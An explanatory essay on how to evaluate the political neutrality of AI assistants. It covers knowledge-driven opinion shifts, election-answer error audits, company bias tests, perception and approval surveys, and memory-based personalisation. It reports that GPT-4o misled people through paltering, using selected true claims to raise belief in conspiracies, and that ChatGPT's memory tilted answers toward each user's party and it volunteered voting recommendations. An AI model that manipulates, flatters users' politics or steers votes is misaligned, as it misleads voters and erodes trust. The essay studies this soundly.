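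Many disputes mix facts and values. Stray argues that nobody can "just present the facts" without some criterion for which facts matter most and how to interpret them, and that even what counts as a single fact is complicated. For example, economists disagree about how many jobs a higher wage would destroy, and someone has to decide whether a cut in hours counts as a lost job. Separating facts from values doesn't prevent uneven shifts either. People's support for a carbon tax depends partly on what they believe about the climate, so correcting those beliefs will also change their answer to the value question.

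Stray's own approach makes more room for the mistaken side. He thinks it would be tiresome for an assistant to keep hedging about the shape of the earth. But when the user believes in a flat earth, he thinks the assistant should include the best arguments for it, out of respect for the people who hold the view, whatever its merits. He hopes the arguments for a round earth will be more convincing. For the minimum wage, an assistant could explain where the $25 rumour came from and why people found it believable, then point to the line in the bill that gives the figure as $15.

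Accuracy should come first when anyone can check the answer against a record, such as the text of a bill. The objection about who decides what is accurate is much stronger for predictions and disputed research. On these questions, an assistant should say how strong the evidence is and who disagrees. In both cases, evaluators should check that the assistant is equally careful about errors on both sides.

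Suppose each side has its own false belief, held by 40% of its members. Correcting either one would persuade half of those who hold it and move each of them 10 points towards the other side. If the assistant mentions the opponents' error in 90% of conversations but the supporters' error in only 50%, then:

opponents' shift = 0.90 × 2 = 1.8 points towards the bill

supporters' shift = 0.50 × 2 = 1.0 point against it

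The net shift is 0.4 points towards the bill. Every correction was accurate, and the shift comes entirely from the errors the assistant did not correct.

### How much of a shift comes from knowledge

If accurate corrections are acceptable, an evaluator will want to know how much of a measured shift they explain. One way to estimate this is to test people's knowledge as well as their opinions, before and after, in both the group that uses the assistant and the control group. The shift then has two parts:

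net shift = (gain in knowledge × effect of that knowledge on opinion) + remainder

Suppose the assistant in the $15 example produced a net shift of 3 points. The share of people with the right figure rose by 20 percentage points among opponents and by 5 among supporters, for an average of 12.5, and didn't change in the control group. If each newly informed person moved 10 points, then:

explained by knowledge = 0.125 × 10 = 1.25 points

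remainder = 3 − 1.25 = 1.75 points

The remainder needs another explanation, such as framing or stronger arguments for one side. But the split depends on the 10-point figure, which the experiment doesn't directly measure. Knowledge would explain only 0.5 points of the shift if the figure were 4 points per person, and 2.5 points if it were 20.

Estimating this figure by comparing participants who learned the right number with those who didn't could bias the result, because participants were randomly assigned to talk to the assistant but not to learn from it. People who were already coming to favor the bill may have been more willing to accept that it set the wage at $15, in which case their opinion affected their knowledge rather than the reverse.

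*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) makes the general point that random assignment to a conversation identifies the effect of the assignment. Identifying the effect of the conversation's content requires further assumptions, because participants help shape that content. In the paper's example, a middle-aged therapist and a young internet troll talk to the same uncivil chatbot. Their conversations could differ greatly, for reasons that also affect their opinions.

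In a second experiment, the evaluator could show a randomly chosen group only one sentence, stating that the bill sets the wage at $15. If this raised the share of people who knew the right figure by 12.5 percentage points and average support by 1.25 points, there would be much better evidence for the estimate of 10 points per person. The estimate would still depend on the assumptions that the sentence affected opinion only through that one belief and that people who learn the figure in a conversation respond to it in the same way.

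The test also limits what the split can show. The remainder includes the effect of anything true and relevant that people learned but the test didn't cover, so a large remainder isn't proof of bias. Lucky guesses on the test add noise, which usually makes knowledge look less influential than it is.

Even if what users learned explains nearly all of the shift in their views, that doesn't prove the assistant was fair, because it can choose which true facts to teach. Suppose it describes three good studies that found no job losses from a higher minimum wage and leaves out three equally good studies that found losses. Its users would do well on a test about the first three studies, and their new knowledge might explain the whole shift. To detect the omission, the test would need questions about facts that are inconvenient for each side.

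The conspiracy experiments show that an AI can mislead people by using accurate claims selectively. When GPT-4o had to use only accurate arguments, it still raised belief in the theories, although just 5.9% of its claims in favour of them were clearly false. In the quarter of those conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5.1 points. Costello and colleagues call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. A fact-checker who examined the claims one at a time would object to very few of them.

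### How often election answers are wrong

An uneven shift is easier to defend if the assistant's corrections are right, but audits from 2026 found many errors in election answers.

| Audit | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026 | Seven chatbots and AI search tools, US elections | 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate; 5.1% of all answers had a clear factual error |
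| Forum AI, May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, US elections | nearly 36% of election answers had at least one factual error |
| Demos, 2026 | Five AI services, 75 questions on the Scottish election | 34.1% of answers had factual errors |

The first set of figures comes from NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, the second from The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) and the third from the technology site Digital Trends.

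The audits used different questions and definitions, so the gap between 5% and 36% doesn't show that chatbots improved between May and October. Counting answers with at least one error also penalises long answers. If each answer makes ten claims, and each claim independently has a 4% chance of being wrong, about a third of answers will contain an error (1 − 0.96¹⁰ = 34%).

Companies also dispute some of the results. In the October audit, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers on voting. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because the researchers ran part of the test through a programming interface instead of the public product. The researchers replied that they had compared the two and found similar results.

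Even a modest error rate can reverse the benefit of correction for a group that is already well informed. Suppose the assistant gives the false figure of $25 in 14% of its answers, borrowing the rate for questions about how to vote, and that wrong answers are as persuasive as right ones. Among supporters, 10% start out wrong and 90% start out right:

newly right = 0.86 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 4.3%

newly wrong = 0.14 × 0.90 × 0.5 = 6.3%

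Supporters end up slightly worse informed than if they had never asked. Opponents still benefit, with 17.2% newly right and 4.2% newly wrong. On these assumptions, an assistant improves a group's knowledge only if it is wrong less often than the group already is. Real errors vary from answer to answer, and some users will spot them, so the damage may be smaller. Users can also check an official source if the assistant points them to one. But when States United Democracy Center studied nearly 1,000 AI answers to voters' questions, it found that the platforms directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

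Errors can also favour a party. Before Hungary's 2026 parliamentary election, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe tested ChatGPT and Gemini with five fictional voters, each matching the positions of one party on the ballot. According to Digital Trends, when a detailed profile matched the opposition party Tisza, ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90% of tests, while the chatbots identified views that matched Fidesz much more consistently. The researchers found no evidence that this was intentional. Tisza had grown quickly since 2024, so the models' training text may have contained too little about it.

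An audit that reports only the overall error rate would miss this kind of imbalance. If users ask about two parties equally often, an assistant that is wrong about each party 10% of the time has the same overall error rate as one that is wrong about the first 20% of the time and never about the second. Auditors should therefore record which side each error helps.

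## What checks of content and approval catch and miss

Most tests of political neutrality examine the answers themselves, as an auditor does when recording which side each error helps. AI companies have models grade political answers. Academic researchers have asked members of the public how slanted an answer looks, or whether they approve of it. These tests usually cost less than an experiment on opinion and can cover many more topics, but they don't measure whether anyone's views changed.

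### Tests that AI models grade

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. For example, a pair might consist of a request for a persuasive essay in favour of raising the minimum wage and a request for an essay against raising it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades the responses. The main score, even-handedness, measures whether the two responses match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Two other scores measure how often responses acknowledge opposing views and how often the model refuses.

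The 2025 version used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran Claude with the standing instructions from its public product but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It notes that such instructions can change the results appreciably, so ChatGPT as people use it may not score the 89% that GPT-5 did here.

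Anthropic has kept using the test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It also says the company was working with three outside organisations on a broader review that includes political conversations. Anthropic says the newer Sonnet 5 performs similarly to earlier models on prompts about bias and integrity.

A high score means that the model treats opposite requests alike. It doesn't mean that each answer is balanced, and many of the requests call for one-sided writing. Suppose 600 users ask for the case in favour of a higher minimum wage and 400 ask for the case against, and each essay moves its reader three points towards the side it argues:

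net shift = 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 points

Even if the model scored 100% for even-handedness, its users would still shift towards favouring a rise, because more of them asked for that side. A test that gives both requests equal weight can't predict the effect on a population that makes one request more often than the other, though it would be harsh to blame the model for the shift.

Even-handedness scores also depend on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. The models were more consistent with each other than the people were, but not necessarily more accurate, since both models could make the same mistakes.

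Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of responses that GPT-5 passed and Claude failed when grading them. In some pairs, one response only said that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked. In others, both sides got a helpful answer, but one answer was noticeably clearer and more persuasive. This second kind of imbalance seems especially likely to change readers' views, and whether the test catches it depends on which model does the grading.

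Anthropic has trained Claude not to generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". This goal is partly about effects, but the company's test measures only the text.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. Its test has about 500 questions, with each of 100 topics phrased in five ways, from an emotionally charged liberal version through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, by looking for five faults:

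- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The second fault is a form of sycophancy, so this test can catch some of the flattery that an average across users would hide. GPT-4o scored 0.107 and an older reasoning model, o3, scored 0.138. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. All the models did worse on charged questions, especially strongly liberal ones.

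These scores are hard to interpret on their own. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, and nobody knows how much a difference of 0.03 would affect a reader's views.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes responses on non-political topics, such as recipes and computer code. Under this estimate, if 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased (0.01% / 1%), and if only 0.1% were political, up to 10% could be.

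The test leaves out behaviour that involves web search, a serious omission for elections. When the Princeton researchers audited ChatGPT just before the November 2026 midterms, its answers cited an average of 7.3 websites.

Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests as proprietary, opaque, confined to the American liberal–conservative divide, and lacking human evaluation. The criticism seems mostly fair to OpenAI, whose post includes only a simplified version of the grading instructions. It is too harsh on Anthropic, which released its questions and grading prompts and made at least some comparison with human graders.

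### Asking people how slanted an answer looks

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). They then had 10,007 Americans compare anonymised answers head to head and judge their partisan slant, which produced 180,126 ratings (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

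On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times Google's. People's average ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

The most convincing part of the result is that the parties largely agreed. Republicans perceived a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in those of seven. People with strong views tend to see even-handed coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the *hostile media effect*. This effect could have explained the result if Republicans alone had perceived a left-wing slant.

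When Westwood and his colleagues instructed models to be neutral, people perceived less slant, trusted the answers more and were more willing to use the model. The neutral answers were also more likely to contain words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex", and readers may have been responding partly to this tone. Adding these words to a lopsided set of arguments might lower an assistant's perceived slant without making its content fairer.

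An assistant with a careful tone, but whose arguments still favour one side, might be more persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that GPT-4.1 changed fewer minds when people had first read a warning about its political bias. A careful tone could have the opposite effect by making readers less wary. They would then perceive less slant even though the net shift in their views had grown.

Hall says that what people perceive as neutral may not be factually correct, and that neutrality is "not a panacea". He also considers surveys of this size too expensive to repeat regularly. He suggests surveying small groups and training a model to predict their ratings, though he told Harrison that AI can't yet do this accurately.

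### The answer both sides approve of most

An answer can have no slant and still be useless. People may see no bias in an assistant's refusal to discuss the minimum wage, but neither side gets what it wanted. Stray and colleagues therefore define a neutral answer by *maximum equal approval*. It is the answer with the highest approval among those that opposing sides approve of equally.

Suppose supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage rate five drafts from 0 to 1.

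| Draft | Supporters' approval | Opponents' approval |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Case for a rise | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Case against a rise | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Long list of studies | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The first step is to discard any draft if another does better with one side and no worse with the other. The refusal and the list of studies drop out, because both sides prefer the two paragraphs. The remaining drafts form the *Pareto frontier*, on which a different draft can please one side more only by pleasing the other less. The second step is to pick the draft on the frontier with the smallest gap in approval:

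maximum equal approval = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |s₁ − s₂|

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' approval scores. The two paragraphs win with a gap of 0.02. The refusal has a gap of 0, but it had already been ruled out.

If small changes of wording can shift approval smoothly from one side to the other, both sides give equal scores at exactly one point on the frontier. But researchers can only find the best of the answers they test, and someone might later write a better one.

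Someone also has to decide which views count as sides. Stray and colleagues use two sides per issue but suggest a rule for choosing more. An answer that represents k positions in a population of n people should include the position of every sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people. With four positions and 1,000 people, a group of 250 would qualify. This rule depends on how many people hold a view, regardless of how good the view is.

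To test the idea, Stray and colleagues recruited 7,434 Americans and chose 20 issues that depend on people's values, including a $15 federal minimum wage. They took 10 questions on each issue from Reddit, some neutral and some charged, and collected eight answers to each question. Five were default answers from different models. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one from each side's perspective and one *balanced answer* with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

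Each participant stated a position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model wrote it. They rated their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" and six other statements. The researchers released the results as a dataset called PARETO.

| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was the best equal-approval answer |
|---|---|---|---|
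| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Conservative perspective | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal perspective | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Grok's default answers show why the definition requires maximum approval as well as equal approval. The two sides approved of them almost equally, but both approved of the balanced answer more. The other four models' defaults were more popular with liberals overall, although on school vouchers and hate speech most of the defaults were more popular with conservatives.

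Each side's approval of the balanced answer was about 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer that took its side, and Stray and colleagues put the average drop below 10%. A company might therefore be able to offer balanced answers without driving away users who would prefer agreement. But the drop reached 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on cutting police funding.

Stray and colleagues attribute these larger losses to people who object to the other side appearing at all, because every balanced answer contained a paragraph for each side. That explanation is plausible but incomplete, since giving each side a paragraph doesn't ensure that the paragraphs are equally good. Conservatives may have found the one against abortion weak. The researchers could check this by asking people who oppose abortion to rate that paragraph by itself.

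The approval levels are also modest. The balanced answer averaged 0.68 or 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 meant that a person neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement of approval and 0.75 meant that they agreed.

The winner on any single issue is also uncertain. The 29,736 approval ratings were spread over 20 issues and eight kinds of answer, so each kind received about 186 ratings per issue, or 93 from each side if the sides were equal in number. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, each side's average would be uncertain by about 0.06 either way, which is as large as the average approval gap for Claude's default answers. The balanced answer's success across 12 of the 20 issues is more reliable than its win or loss on any one of them.

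### Approval of an answer that persuades

An answer can receive maximum equal approval and still change people's minds. Stray and colleagues accept this. They repeat Stray's objection to an assistant that never persuades, and write that if one side truly has better arguments, "they *should* persuade".

An approval check is meant to favor answers that give each side's strongest arguments. "Strongest" can't mean most persuasive, because deception can persuade, so people on both sides judge the answer. Supporters of a higher minimum wage, for example, should disapprove if their own case is weak or the opposing case is misleading, and opponents should do the same. Ideally, an answer that both sides approve of contains the best fair case for each.

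Approval checks will probably catch faults that readers can see. They are less likely to catch an omission that neither side knows about. If an answer leaves out a good study of job losses that few opponents have heard of, opponents won't mark it down for that. Participants in the conspiracy experiments also judged conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory and those that argued against it to be about equally unbiased.

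The PARETO study also asked people to rate the statement "This AI response is fair". On average, they scored a balanced answer at most 2% lower than one that simply took their side. The difference between the two answers showed up only in the other side's ratings, so a company that surveys each user about that user's own answers could easily miss it.

The study can't show how much the balanced answers changed participants' views, because participants stated their positions only once, before reading. Some may have reconsidered. One participant who praised a default answer by Gemini on the minimum wage wrote, "I didn't think of it that way before. It can hurt people as well." This participant may also have become less favourable to raising the minimum wage.

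A repeat of the study could measure both approval and effect by asking people for their positions on a finer scale before and after they read. In the original study, each kind of answer received about 3,700 approval ratings. Pooled across issues, and with a control group of the same size that read nothing political, that many responses could detect an average shift of about d = 0.065, even without adjusting for earlier views. The repeat would also provide the missing comparison between a balanced answer's approval and its net shift.

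### When every user gets a different answer

Participants in the approval study rated fixed answers, and Anthropic's test examines single replies to short prompts. Neither can show what an assistant writes for a user whose past conversations it can draw on. Fisher and colleagues use the term *uniform neutrality* for giving similar answers to everyone, whatever the system knows about them:

M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

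A test that gives the model no information about the user covers only that one case, so it can't show whether the model would answer the same question the same way if it had different information about the user.

The Princeton researchers tested this with real accounts. They sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off, because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. They could then subtract its ordinary variation:

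effect of memory = difference between answers with and without memory − difference between two answers in the same setting

Princeton CITP reports that, before the election, memory moved the slant of answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Answers to Democrats moved 0.11 towards the Democratic side and answers to Republicans moved 0.08 towards the Republican side, which put the two groups' answers 0.19 further apart. With memory on, 19% of answers were at least a point closer to the user's party on the seven-point scale, and 14% were at least a point further away.

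Memory affected the order in which answers named the candidates. For Democratic users, the share of answers that listed the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48%. Memory made no difference to the political lean of the websites cited or to the tone used about each candidate, so an auditor who checked only sources and tone would have missed the shift towards the user's party.

A small slant towards each user's own views would also do well in an approval survey. Suppose an assistant's answer on the minimum wage is balanced without memory of the user, but using memory tilts it slightly towards a rise for supporters and against one for opponents. The answer without memory still passes a content check, the slants cancel out when averaged across users, and people on both sides may approve more than before. The fault appears only when somebody compares the answers the two groups received.

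*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) gives one reason why an assistant that is balanced under plain conditions might not stay balanced under others. Tam compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model often continued political sentences in a partisan voice before the training and listed several perspectives afterwards. But the direction in its activations that separates Democratic from Republican text was still there, and earlier work had shown that pushing the activations along it could make the output more partisan. Tam suggests that inferring and amplifying a user's party could have the same effect. The evidence comes from a single small model released in 2024, so it doesn't explain what ChatGPT did.

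The Princeton researchers repeated their audit between November 11 and 14, 2026, with 167 users in the same five states. The pull towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations (p = 0.07), close to the earlier figure. The two results don't show that the pull weakened.

The voting advice did change. Outright recommendations appeared in 2 of 576 answers before the election. A week after it, according to Princeton CITP, they appeared in 34 of 616, and most favoured Democrats. Half came with memory on and half with memory off, so personalisation doesn't seem to have caused them.

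The researchers had changed the question from whom users should vote for to whom they should have voted for, so they can't tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the past tense or to the end of the campaign. Asking about an earlier race in the past tense, while a new campaign is under way, would help separate the two. Either way, a company that tested its assistant once in October would have missed the November behaviour.

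The audits also found a larger slant than personalisation. On news questions repeated in both rounds, answers averaged about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side each time, roughly ten times the average pull towards a user's own party. Two AI models assigned these scores and may have counted unflattering but relevant facts as slant. Still, a test with fixed questions could have detected this shared lean, so such a test remains useful alongside one with real accounts.

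### When content and effect disagree

An evaluator who checks both the text and its effect can get four combinations of results.

| Content | Users' views | A case | What to conclude | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | No shift | A chatbot built for balance informs voters about the parties and leaves their opinions of them unchanged | No sign of a problem for these users and this version | Whether the study could detect a small shift; whether the sides moved apart; answers with memory on |
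| Balanced | Shift | Two equally good paragraphs on the minimum wage move readers three points towards a rise | The shift needs a reason, but isn't yet evidence of bias | Which arguments were new to readers; missing facts; the effect of a reference source |
| Slanted | Shift | Chatbots told to share opinions favour Biden, and voters move towards him | The text needs correcting, and its slant probably matters | Whether the shift disappears once the text is fair |
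| Slanted | No shift | The same chatbots favour Biden, and the average among his existing supporters stays at 93.1 out of 100 | The text still fails, even though these users didn't move | Other audiences; room to move on the scale; whether readers noticed the slant |

The second case is invented because the published experiments haven't yet paired an independent check of an answer's balance with a measured shift.

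Slanted text that changes nobody's views does not prove that a chatbot is neutral, though this is the easiest result to misread and a company might present it as proof. Many of Biden's supporters were already at the end of the scale, so their answers could not move further in his favor, and the same chatbots did move other voters.

Readers might also notice a slant and discount it. Opponents of a higher minimum wage who ignore a lopsided answer keep their views, but they learn nothing from the assistant and have good reason not to trust it again. If neutrality is meant to keep the trust of both sides, the assistant has failed. The slant could also start to change readers' views later, if the assistant gained a better reputation or attracted readers who knew less about the subject.

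### Whether to judge the text or its effect first

One argument for putting content first is that developers control it. They can rewrite a weak paragraph, but they don't decide which arguments users have already heard. The same two-paragraph answer about raising the minimum wage could have no effect in June and move readers three points in October, after business groups have advertised against an increase. It would be strange to say that the answer had become biased. Existing rules such as the US order on federal AI purchases fit this view, since they concern responses and intentions.

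Content is cheap to inspect as well. Anthropic's test produces 2,700 answers, and a model can grade them without anyone recruiting a single participant. An outsider can rerun it with the published questions. By contrast, showing that one answer shifts opinion by no more than d = 0.05 takes about 2,500 people in each of two groups, even with a good adjustment for earlier views. Doing that separately for all 150 topics would take:

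150 × 2 × 2,500 = 750,000 people

A team could recruit far fewer people by pooling its topics, but it would then measure only the average effect across them. It could miss opposite leans on guns and taxes that cancel out.

One argument for measuring effects is that only they show whether a difference in the text matters. A judge can count caveats, compare word counts and note which candidate comes first, but this doesn't show whether the order of names affects readers, or whether a slant of a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale changes anyone's views.

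Without evidence about effects on users' views, a company may also work on the wrong features. For example, it could train an assistant to add "however" to every argument, which could raise its score for acknowledging opposing views but leave the arguments as one-sided as before.

Both arguments are partly right, and the cost of each method suggests how to combine them. A company can check the text of every kind of political answer, collect approval ratings from both sides for some of them, and run opinion experiments on a few. The experiments are most useful when they compare two versions of an answer that differ in one feature, such as which side comes first or whether a particular study appears. If changing that feature shifts readers' views, the text check should count it, and if a large experiment finds almost no effect, the check can give it less weight.

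The experiments should also include some randomly chosen answers that passed every check of content and approval. If a company tests only the answers that failed, it will never find a balanced answer that shifts readers' views.
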